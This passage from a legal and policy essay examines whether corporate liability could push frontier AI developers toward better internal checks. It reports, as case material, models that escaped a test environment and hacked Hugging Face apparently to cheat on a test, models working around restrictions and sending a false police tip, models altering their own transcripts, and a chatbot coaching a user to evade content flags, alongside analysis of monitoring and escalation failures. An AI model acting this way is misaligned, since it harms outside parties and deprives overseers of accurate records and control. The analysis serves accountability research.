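These swings in policy could help researchers deal with the selection problem. A company that settled just before a change may closely resemble one that settled just after it, yet only the first may have had to accept a monitor. Comparing such companies would come closer to an experiment than any study so far, as long as prosecutors did not change other settlement terms at the same time.

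## Whether the argument fits frontier AI developers

Prosecutors said Boeing did not reform even under a settlement. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their internal checks within months of learning that their models had broken into other organizations' computers, although no court had convicted either company. These companies can evidently improve their checks after a failure without being convicted. Whether the threat of conviction would make them build better checks before a failure depends largely on who controls them and what those people stand to lose.

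### Who can overrule management

At the leading AI developers, a few people or a special body choose the directors, rather than shareholders at large.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Separate from management? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Formally, but the two boards overlap |
| Anthropic | A trust and the founders, who share the choice | Partly, since the founders include the chief executive |
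| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold about half the votes in its parent, Alphabet | Partly, since both are directors but neither is chief executive |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes | No, he is the chief executive |
| xAI | Elon Musk, who controls its owner, SpaceX | No |

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders get a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters and no claim on profits. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust fills only three of the seven board seats alone, and the other shareholders, led by the founders, fill three more. The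 trust nominates the seventh director, but a committee that the founders will probably control has to agree, so the trust can't fill a majority of the seats without that committee's approval.

The founders can also overrule the trust if employees side with them, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust gains much more power if most of the founders leave. Once the number of remaining founders has stayed below three for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, and the founders' special share disappears when it ends.

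Under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. But when OpenAI adopted its present structure that October, the boards of the foundation and the company had nearly the same members. A board's formal power can also fail in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within days, after most employees threatened to leave.

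### Committees, channels and outside reviewers

Below board level, companies mostly check themselves. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own safety leaders, who assess whether safeguards are adequate and make recommendations to management. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models pose little risk of catastrophe, and includes sections on internal review, monitoring and the limits of that monitoring. Outsiders test particular models, and security firms certify particular controls. But by late 2025 there was little evidence that anyone audited a developer's governance as a whole, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025).

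METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, is the outsider with the most access. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. If limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve, regardless of what the company's committees do.

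A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research by July. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

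These reviews depended on the company's consent. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it removed nothing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff for the November work, but that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR researchers the same access as employees. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed this but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

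Less is public about the other developers. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not xAI, took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

Employees can report problems that outside reviewers miss. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. Some employees have gone to the public instead. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Robinson thinks culture matters more than any particular rule, and Arlen and Kornhauser argue much the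 same about ordinary companies.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it switched off safeguards included in the versions its customers use. Many copies of the models, which were supposed to work alone and offline, found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently looking for ways to cheat on the test. About 700 copies took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

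OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows how often the company had part of the information it needed:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw a model using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27.** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
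- **July 5.** After an outage, responders found that the models had taken administrator control of an internal service. They repaired it, and testing resumed on July 7. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance.
- **July 17.** Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
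- **July 19.** An alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network led to the investigation that connected its models to the attack the next day.

OpenAI's monitoring had therefore partly worked by June 27, two weeks before the attack. The worse failure was in escalation, because what one team knew did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. The alert that finally led to action concerned harm to OpenAI's own systems, and Hugging Face itself discovered the harm it had suffered.

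OpenAI's strongest safeguards protected its customers. In its preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround its commercial coding product cut the models' tendency to break into other systems by more than 99%. OpenAI had a technical reason to leave these out, since it wanted to measure the models' raw ability. But giving customers the strongest protection also fits Armour and colleagues' finding that companies lose reputation for harming their own customers but not for harming outsiders.

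Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the scope of their work, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The public account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

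### Anthropic's disclosures and the companies' repairs

The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic engaged METR for eight weeks to investigate four cases in which Anthropic's own models had broken into outside systems. The article is a hostile opinion piece that also questions METR's independence because of personal ties between the two organizations. Anthropic reported on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable".

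Both companies made substantial changes:

- **OpenAI** locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed other training runs. It extended automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behavior staff must escalate and who may order a stop.
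- **Anthropic** suspended live internet access in its internal tests. It later described real-time monitoring for web-search tests that still need a connection, according to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but this is a test in hindsight on an incident the company had already studied. The changes also don't show that legal risk is irrelevant. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its models were responsible, so OpenAI had reason to expect legal scrutiny.

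Companies can also withdraw voluntary checks. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the company's current safety policy abandons its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot show that risks are acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly steps the company had taken, including delaying a model and supporting SB 53. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these steps were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. A legal duty would apply regardless of the company's motives.

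### From the penalty to the people in control

Shareholders may bear more of the loss from a penalty at an AI developer than at a bank. Banks' customers seldom leave over harm to outsiders, but a business that gives an AI model access to its computers has good reason to care if the same developer's models broke into someone else's. No event study has yet tested this.

Investors in Anthropic have also had unusually clear warnings. In the S-1's roughly 94 pages of risk factors, Anthropic warns that its models may act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic also tells investors AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Chakravorti (2026),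 in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger. Even so, someone who buys shares after reading these warnings can hardly complain, as the New York Central's lawyers did, that a fine punishes innocent stockholders.

Those shareholders could do little to change the board. The difference from ordinary companies is smaller than it appears, because large investors rarely use their power to punish boards for poor compliance. Founder control may even strengthen the link between penalties and decisions. A controlling founder who owns a tenth of a $1.5 trillion company loses $15 billion if the shares fall by 10%, and can order changes the same day.

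A founder can also ignore everyone else, and founders care about more than money. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their wealth to charity, so charities would bear much of their loss. By design, the trustees lose no money when the company pays a fine. If they restrain management, they will do so because they believe in the trust's purpose or want to avoid the blame for a conviction.

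### What directors owe when little is illegal

Delaware directors face their strictest oversight duties when breaking a law could severely harm the company. Any important law on model safety would very likely fit that description for a developer that sells little besides AI models, as food safety law did for the ice cream maker Blue Bell. In this respect, directors of OpenAI and Anthropic would have stronger duties than directors of a company with many products.

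But few such laws exist. No general federal statute tells a developer how to contain a model during a test. If a board knew that containment was weak and accepted the danger for the sake of speed, a court might treat this as a business risk, like the bond investments that led to Silicon Valley Bank's failure. A break-in by a person would plainly be a crime, but it is much less clear whether a break-in by a model would make the company guilty. Without a violation of law, a suit for failed oversight would probably not succeed. Directors of frontier AI developers therefore have a weaker duty than directors of drug makers or banks, whose regulators have written detailed rules.

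Liability to outsiders could fill part of this gap. Petrin argues in *Corporate Accountability for AI* that court decisions about harm from AI will shape directors' duties inside the company, and that a successful lawsuit can be a warning that obliges directors to pay closer attention. He acknowledges that courts have barely addressed directors' duties concerning AI. Arlen's approach based on misleading statements is also available, so the board must make sure that every published safety report is accurate.

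OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against the public good. Delaware lets shareholders sue to enforce this duty if they own 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of its stock. $2 million is about a millionth of Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, the low end of its reported valuations. But unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no personal conflict who strikes the balance badly has not acted in bad faith, and so can be protected from damages. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas company, so it can bar derivative suits by small shareholders.

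### Testing, recording and publishing

A company that looks for dangerous behavior in its models creates evidence that it knew of the danger. Suppose a flaw in a model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. The fine is $1 billion if the developer did not know about the flaw and $5 billion if it knew and released the model anyway. Testing would reveal the flaw, and repairing it would cost $50 million.

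If the developer doesn't test, its expected fine is $20 million. If it tests, it must either spend $50 million on the repair or face an expected fine of $100 million, so not testing is cheaper. The law can correct this by imposing the $5 billion fine whenever a reasonable test would have found the flaw. The expected fine for not testing then rises to $100 million, which makes testing and repairing the cheaper choice. Arlen and Kraakman propose this remedy for employee crime, but applying it here would require a court to decide what counts as a reasonable test while testing methods are still changing.

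Liability would probably discourage candor before it discouraged testing. Developers need tests to build and sell their products, but they can choose what to write down and publish. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* shows that Anthropic's August risk report has sections on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and on training a model directly on misaligned behavior. Prosecutors could quote such admissions. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic told Congress that its hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position it later walked back. Companies already have reasons to describe their failures favorably, and the risk of prosecution would add another.

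In a footnote to the Hugging Face investigation, METR wrote that concern about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in had affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. If companies are this nervous about an invited, unpaid reviewer, they would be much more nervous about a prosecutor with the power to demand the same transcripts.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *Catastrophic Liability*, that good records lower a responsible developer's legal exposure. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough documentation of governance can reduce liability. They also cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owners were held liable for not carrying a working radio, even though few tugs had one. By that reasoning, a developer could not excuse a missing safety test by showing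 that its rivals skipped it too. But these examples come from civil law, and records help a defendant only when they show that it acted on what it found. OpenAI's records of late May and June would not obviously have helped it.

On balance, this link is weaker than in ordinary companies. If a bank stops monitoring its staff, its customers, regulators and counterparties may still notice a fraud. Hardly anyone outside a developer can see how an unreleased model behaves, so the law depends heavily on what the developer chooses to record.

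### Harm larger than the company

Coffee's deterrence trap is unusually severe for catastrophes. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, far more than most companies that face a fine, but it has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Suppose the company is worth $1.5 trillion, and that each year there is a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. Shareholders can lose at most the whole company, so their expected loss is only $1.5 billion a year, and they would reject a safeguard that cost $2 billion a year even if it removed the danger entirely.

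Customers and regulators might destroy the company after a catastrophe whether or not it is fined. In that case even a modest fine adds no deterrence, and a higher one would not help. Insurance may not cover the difference either, since Anthropic warns in its S-1 that it may be unable to insure against damages on that scale. The United States handled a similar problem in nuclear power by capping liability at the insurance available to the industry, but as Kierans and colleagues note, the cap does not limit the harm an accident can do.

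Fines for smaller failures could help. If a company would have one serious containment failure a year without the safeguard, a fine of slightly more than $500 million for each would make the $2 billion safeguard worth buying. This assumes that the safeguard also prevents those failures and that the authorities learn of every one. The company is often the first to know, and a large fine gives it a reason to say nothing. The scheme would therefore need a much heavier penalty for concealment. A solvent company could still pay that penalty, because no catastrophe would have happened yet.

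Coffee's equity fine also suits a young company whose market value far exceeds its cash. Anthropic could pay a $300 billion fine in shares but not in cash. However, the founders' special share would still carry 50.1% of the votes no matter how many new shares a court ordered the company to issue. The founders would lose money on the stock they own, but a hostile buyer could not use the new shares to threaten their control. The threat of a takeover was part of what Coffee expected executives to fear.

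### What an internal audit function would add

Liability is supposed to produce checks that work before a disaster. Gomez and colleagues describe one in detail. Internal auditors are common in public companies and banks, where they test whether controls work and report directly to the board. At an AI developer, the auditors could examine three layers:

| What they examine | Example | Cost and disruption | How quickly findings go out of date |
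|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect what it can really do | High | Quickly |
| The systems around it | Whether monitoring detects misuse and staff respond | Medium | More slowly |
| Governance | Whether warnings reach people who can stop a test or release | Low | Slowest |

The third row covers what went wrong at OpenAI in June. An auditor could have traced a sample of alerts, asked who learned of each one and checked whether that person had authority to halt a test. This requires much less technical expertise than judging whether a model is safe, and Gomez and colleagues rate it the cheapest of the three.

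Gomez and colleagues favor an in-house chief auditor, who would protect secrets such as the files that make up a model and could bring in outside specialists for more independence. Auditors could see the most sensitive material only in a secure room or for a limited time. Developers released a major model about every 110 days when Gomez and colleagues wrote, so a yearly audit would span about three releases, which makes the right frequency harder to settle. They suggest auditing different controls at different intervals, with rapid reviews where needed.

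The proposal rests on auditing standards and experience in other industries, and it includes no trial at an AI developer. Executives can ignore what auditors tell them, as they did at TD Bank. But an audit reliably puts the warning on record. Directors who receive it can no longer say that nobody told them, which makes it easier to hold them responsible if they ignore a breach of law. A board that fears liability more than accidents may therefore prefer not to have auditors.

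### Monitoring models and employees

A company can deter an employee by threatening dismissal, which it cannot do with a model, but it can inspect a model's written reasoning, test thousands of copies, retrain it or shut it down, all of which would be impossible or illegal with staff. The last step in the argument, that better checks lead to less harm, could therefore be stronger for a model's behavior than for an ordinary firm, if the checks are good enough.

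In Arlen and Kraakman's terms, controls that block a dangerous action before it happens are preventive measures, and controls that review records afterwards are policing measures. A plain fine can discourage policing. Anthropic uses both, and OpenAI's plans combine alerts with the power to stop an experiment. A penalty that gave no credit for later review would push developers toward relying on blocking alone, and they would learn less about the failures that blocking misses.

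The records may also be unreliable. METR found that models had altered parts of their own transcripts in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The blood plasma company was guilty because its staff had falsified the logs. If a developer's models falsify the logs, there is no guilty employee, so the threat of punishment affects only the people who decide how much to spend on independent records.

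## Whether present criminal law reaches AI developers

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to improve a test result, and nobody can prosecute a model. If an OpenAI employee had done it, prosecutors could have charged the employee and probably OpenAI too. To convict a developer over something its model did, prosecutors usually have to show that a person at the company committed a crime.

### The missing human

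Under respondeat superior, the offender must be an employee or other agent of the company. The UK's senior manager test requires a senior manager, and a failure-to-prevent offense requires a person who performs services for the company. An AI model is none of these, because the law does not recognize it as a person. Australia's corporate culture test allows the fault element to be found in the company's culture, but an employee, agent or officer must still have carried out the physical act.

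Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, calls this an accountability gap, because there may be real victims but no obvious person to punish. Prosecutors therefore have to look at the people behind the model. According to an article on Mondaq, liability turns on whether those people intended the model to help with wrongdoing, knew that criminal use was likely, or consciously ignored clear risks. Which of these is enough depends on the crime.

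Strict liability offenses do not require a guilty mind, but neither the US nor the UK has a general offense of this kind covering the behavior of AI models.

Courts might one day treat an AI agent like an employee. A Just Security article predicts that attempts to hold companies criminally liable on this basis will become more likely as AI systems take over more of the companies' work. A court would then have to decide whether the agent acted within its "employment" and to benefit the company. In the Hugging Face case, the models were working on a task OpenAI had set, but a score they got by cheating was of no use to OpenAI. Even if a court found some benefit, most serious crimes would still require mens rea, a guilty state of mind, and the law does not treat a model as having one.

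Civil liability is easier to establish than criminal liability when a claim, such as negligence, does not require a guilty mind. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligence because its website chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

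### A model that breaks into another company

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. The staff who ran OpenAI's test wanted the models to exploit software flaws, but only inside the test. To convict the company, prosecutors would have to prove that at least one employee meant the models to enter outsiders' computers, or ran the test while practically certain that they would. Recklessness about a possible break-in would not be enough.

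OpenAI's staff let the tests continue despite the warnings in May and June. This is good evidence that people ignored a risk, but much weaker evidence that any of them expected an attack on another company.

Prosecutors could try to combine what different employees knew, as the court allowed in the Bank of New England case. Some staff knew that the models were exchanging messages and going online, and others knew that the models had seized control of an internal service. Together these facts make the danger look obvious. But combining them helps prove the company's knowledge, and the hacking law requires intent.

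The result could have been different if the models had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died. Reckless killing is a crime in most US states, so prosecutors could have based a case on the risk that staff had ignored. American criminal law therefore protects outsiders from a developer's recklessness much better when someone dies than when a model only steals data or damages a business.

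In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorized. Under the senior manager test, the company would be liable only if that offender were a senior manager. On-call staff would not normally qualify, and the leaders in charge of OpenAI's response had not understood the danger. The failure to pass warnings upward, which helped the attack happen, would therefore also help protect the company from conviction. The offense of failing to prevent fraud would not apply either, because hacking is not one of the crimes it covers.

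One American case suggests who is most at risk of prosecution when a test goes wrong. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" by the company but charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming device. In an AI test, the equivalent might be a junior engineer on call.

### A chatbot that helps a user plan violence

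When a user commits the crime, prosecutors can try to treat the developer as an accomplice. American law generally counts someone as an accomplice only if they deliberately helped and wanted the crime to succeed, so knowing that some customers are criminals is not enough.

Just Security compares two federal cases. Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution ads to hide what they were selling and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings from officials, but gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial, after the judge expressed doubt that they could prove intent. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot looks much more like FedEx, because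 most people use the chatbot lawfully and the developer did not design it for criminals.

The chatbot itself can behave more like Backpage's staff. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* recounts a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to present violent scenarios as fictional to "never get flagged again". If an employee had given that advice, it would have resembled the coaching that helped convict Backpage's officers. Because it came from a model, a prosecutor would need evidence that someone at OpenAI wanted the model to give such advice.

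A charge of reckless or negligent killing would not require anyone at the company to have wanted the crime. Indiana prosecutors brought such a charge against Ford after three people died in a fire in a Pinto, a car whose fuel tank was prone to catch fire in a crash. They argued that executives had known of the defect and put cost first, but the jury acquitted the company. In another case, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder and involuntary manslaughter after her dog killed a neighbor in San Francisco. She had ignored advice to muzzle her two dogs, which had been involved in about 30 earlier incidents.

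An AI developer would be in a position comparable to Knoller's if it received repeated, credible warnings that its model was contributing to specific and serious harm, and then decided not to use available safeguards. Knowing only in general that people misuse chatbots would fall well short.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting shows how hard the cases in between would be. OpenAI closed the shooter's first account in June 2025 for violent content. It did not tell the police, because it judged that the material fell short of an "imminent and credible risk", according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The shooter then opened a second account. OpenAI had therefore identified this particular user as a problem eight months before the attack, which is far more than knowing in general that people misuse its product. But prosecutors would still have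 to prove that someone at OpenAI recognized a serious danger and consciously disregarded it, and that the company had a legal duty to act or contributed to the deaths through its own conduct. Altman later published a letter regretting that nobody had alerted the authorities, but that would not by itself prove recklessness.

The UK has an offense that does not depend on finding a guilty individual. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it organizes its activities causes a death through a gross breach of a duty of care, and senior management's failings are a substantial part of the breach. Poor escalation of warnings could count against a developer. However, the offense covers only deaths, and prosecutors would have to show that the company owed the victim a duty of care. If a chatbot user killed someone, a court might also hold that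 the user's free choice, rather than the chatbot, caused the death.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On April 21, 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, on the theory that OpenAI was an accomplice. Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Because ChatGPT is not a person, his prosecutors need to find a person at OpenAI who had the required state of mind.

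They subpoenaed:

- all policies and internal training materials, from March 2024 to April 2026, on users who threaten to harm themselves or others
- all policies and training materials from the same period on cooperating with police and reporting crimes, with the date of every change
- organization charts naming executives, directors, department heads and senior managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting
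- a list of everyone working on ChatGPT on those dates, with their roles
- OpenAI's public statements about the shooting

The charts and staff lists would help prosecutors work out who was responsible for what. The policies could show that OpenAI had no rule for reporting a threat, or had one that staff ignored. But the published list of requested records does not include emails, test results or internal warnings. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that a more compelling case would probably involve internal documents showing that the company recognized the risks but did not take them seriously enough.

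Experts AFP consulted thought the most plausible charges were recklessness or negligence. Such charges are often misdemeanors with light sentences, although Tokson thinks even a modest sentence could badly damage a company's reputation. Garrett stressed the high burden of proof and said regulation would be more sensible.

Federal charges look unlikely too. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that developers of neutral tools should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse unless they had criminal intent. He was talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, but an analysis in Just Security suggests the department would take the same view of AI. Florida's prosecutors do not have to follow the department's view.

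OpenAI says that it has cooperated with the police and that its models repeatedly encouraged the suspects in two Florida shooting cases to seek real-world support (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). In civil suits by victims and their families, it has argued that it could not have known what the FSU shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

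What OpenAI knew about the suspect is in dispute. A lawyer for one victim's family claims that the company had identified him as a potential risk and failed to alert the authorities, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general probes OpenAI over alleged risks to minors*. Documents supporting that claim would help prosecutors more than anything the chatbot told the suspect.

Uthmeier has since widened the inquiry to the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. In September he said his office was examining how aware and involved executives were, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). The same day, he called for a new law imposing criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes, which suggests he is not sure the present law is enough.

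By early December 2026, Florida had announced no charges against OpenAI. The accused shooter, Phoenix Ikner, goes on trial on June 8, 2027. WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* reports that his lawyers have asked the state for what it learned from the investigation of ChatGPT, including anything that might help him avoid conviction or reduce his punishment.

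### Inquiries in Arizona, France and Canada

Arizona is investigating a case closer to the Hugging Face attack. In November 2026 its attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". She did not name the other companies or the banks, according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. If customers had asked the agents to log in to their accounts, prosecutors would first have to show that the access was unauthorized, and if nobody had, they would face the problem of intent.

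In France, prosecutors searched the Paris offices of the social network X in February 2026. Their investigation includes Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes produced by Grok, the chatbot of X's sister company xAI. Spreading such material can be a crime in France, so prosecutors would not have to connect Grok's output to a user's later violence, as Florida must. They would still have to attribute the crime to the company through its governing bodies or representatives.

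Canadian police are investigating the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but the known cases against OpenAI over it are civil. The government of British Columbia, survivors and witnesses are suing the company for negligence in a federal court in California. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that the judge ordered the release of most of the conversations on December 3, 2026. OpenAI had given the police investigation as one reason to keep them secret, but the police had not asked for secrecy. Civil suits like this one can bring out evidence that prosecutors later use.

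### California's civil suit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, such as a factory that pollutes a river. He also alleges that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law.

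Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety. TV3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports that he called the attack the predictable result of an internal culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety and responsibility. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents (SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*).

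A claim about culture is easier to use in Bonta's case than in a US criminal case, because he does not have to identify an employee who committed a crime and has to prove his case only on the balance of probabilities. The missed warnings of May and June fall short of criminal intent, but they could be strong evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The first order could improve internal checks directly, without depending on shareholders or directors to respond to a fine. The second would deter less than it seems, because a developer that only has to return the profit when caught still profits on average. It may also be hard to determine how much OpenAI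 earned from an unsafe test.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. If other developers have the same problem, that supports a rule for the whole industry, but it does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

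The allegation about undisclosed incidents also raises the possibility of deception, for which present criminal law could reach a developer more easily. Boeing was criminally charged with deceiving its regulator, and prosecutors could attribute that deception to two pilots. OpenAI filed documents for a stock offering in June 2026. If an employee deliberately misled investors about safety in such a filing, that could be securities fraud, and under respondeat superior the company could be guilty too. California has not accused anyone at OpenAI of that crime, and leaving out an incident is not necessarily fraud.

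### What the state frontier AI laws threaten

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and $3 million for later ones. The California and New York laws set civil penalties, and neither makes it a crime to break these duties.

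Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The fines are tiny for the largest companies. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). New York's maximum fine for a first violation is 0.002% of that, or about ten minutes' revenue. If holding back a model for a day cost OpenAI just 1% of that day's revenue, it would lose about $1.4 million, which is more than the fine, so a developer that compared only these two sums would release the model.

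### What these laws could mean for directors

The laws may affect directors more than one would expect from the fines. A *Caremark* suit generally needs a breach of law, and until recently few laws covered how a developer tests its models. SB 53 turns some of a developer's own promises into legal duties. If a company's published framework says it will test every model for dangerous hacking ability before release, and managers skip the test, they have broken state law as well as company policy. Shareholders could then ask whether the board had any system for detecting such violations.

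They would still have to show that the board acted in bad faith and that its neglect caused the company a loss. A $1 million fine would hardly justify a suit, so the violation would have to lead to a larger loss, such as business customers leaving after a break-in that the skipped test would have prevented.

The laws also give directors more warnings, which they are not allowed to consciously ignore. Directors receive quarterly reports of employees' concerns under SB 53, and the Illinois audits could give them an outside assessment of whether the company is keeping its promises.

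But developers write their own frameworks, and shareholders have much more to enforce in one that promises specific tests than in one that promises only to "consider" testing. Directors who worry about being sued therefore have a reason to keep the company's promises vague.

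## Proposed offenses for AI developers compared

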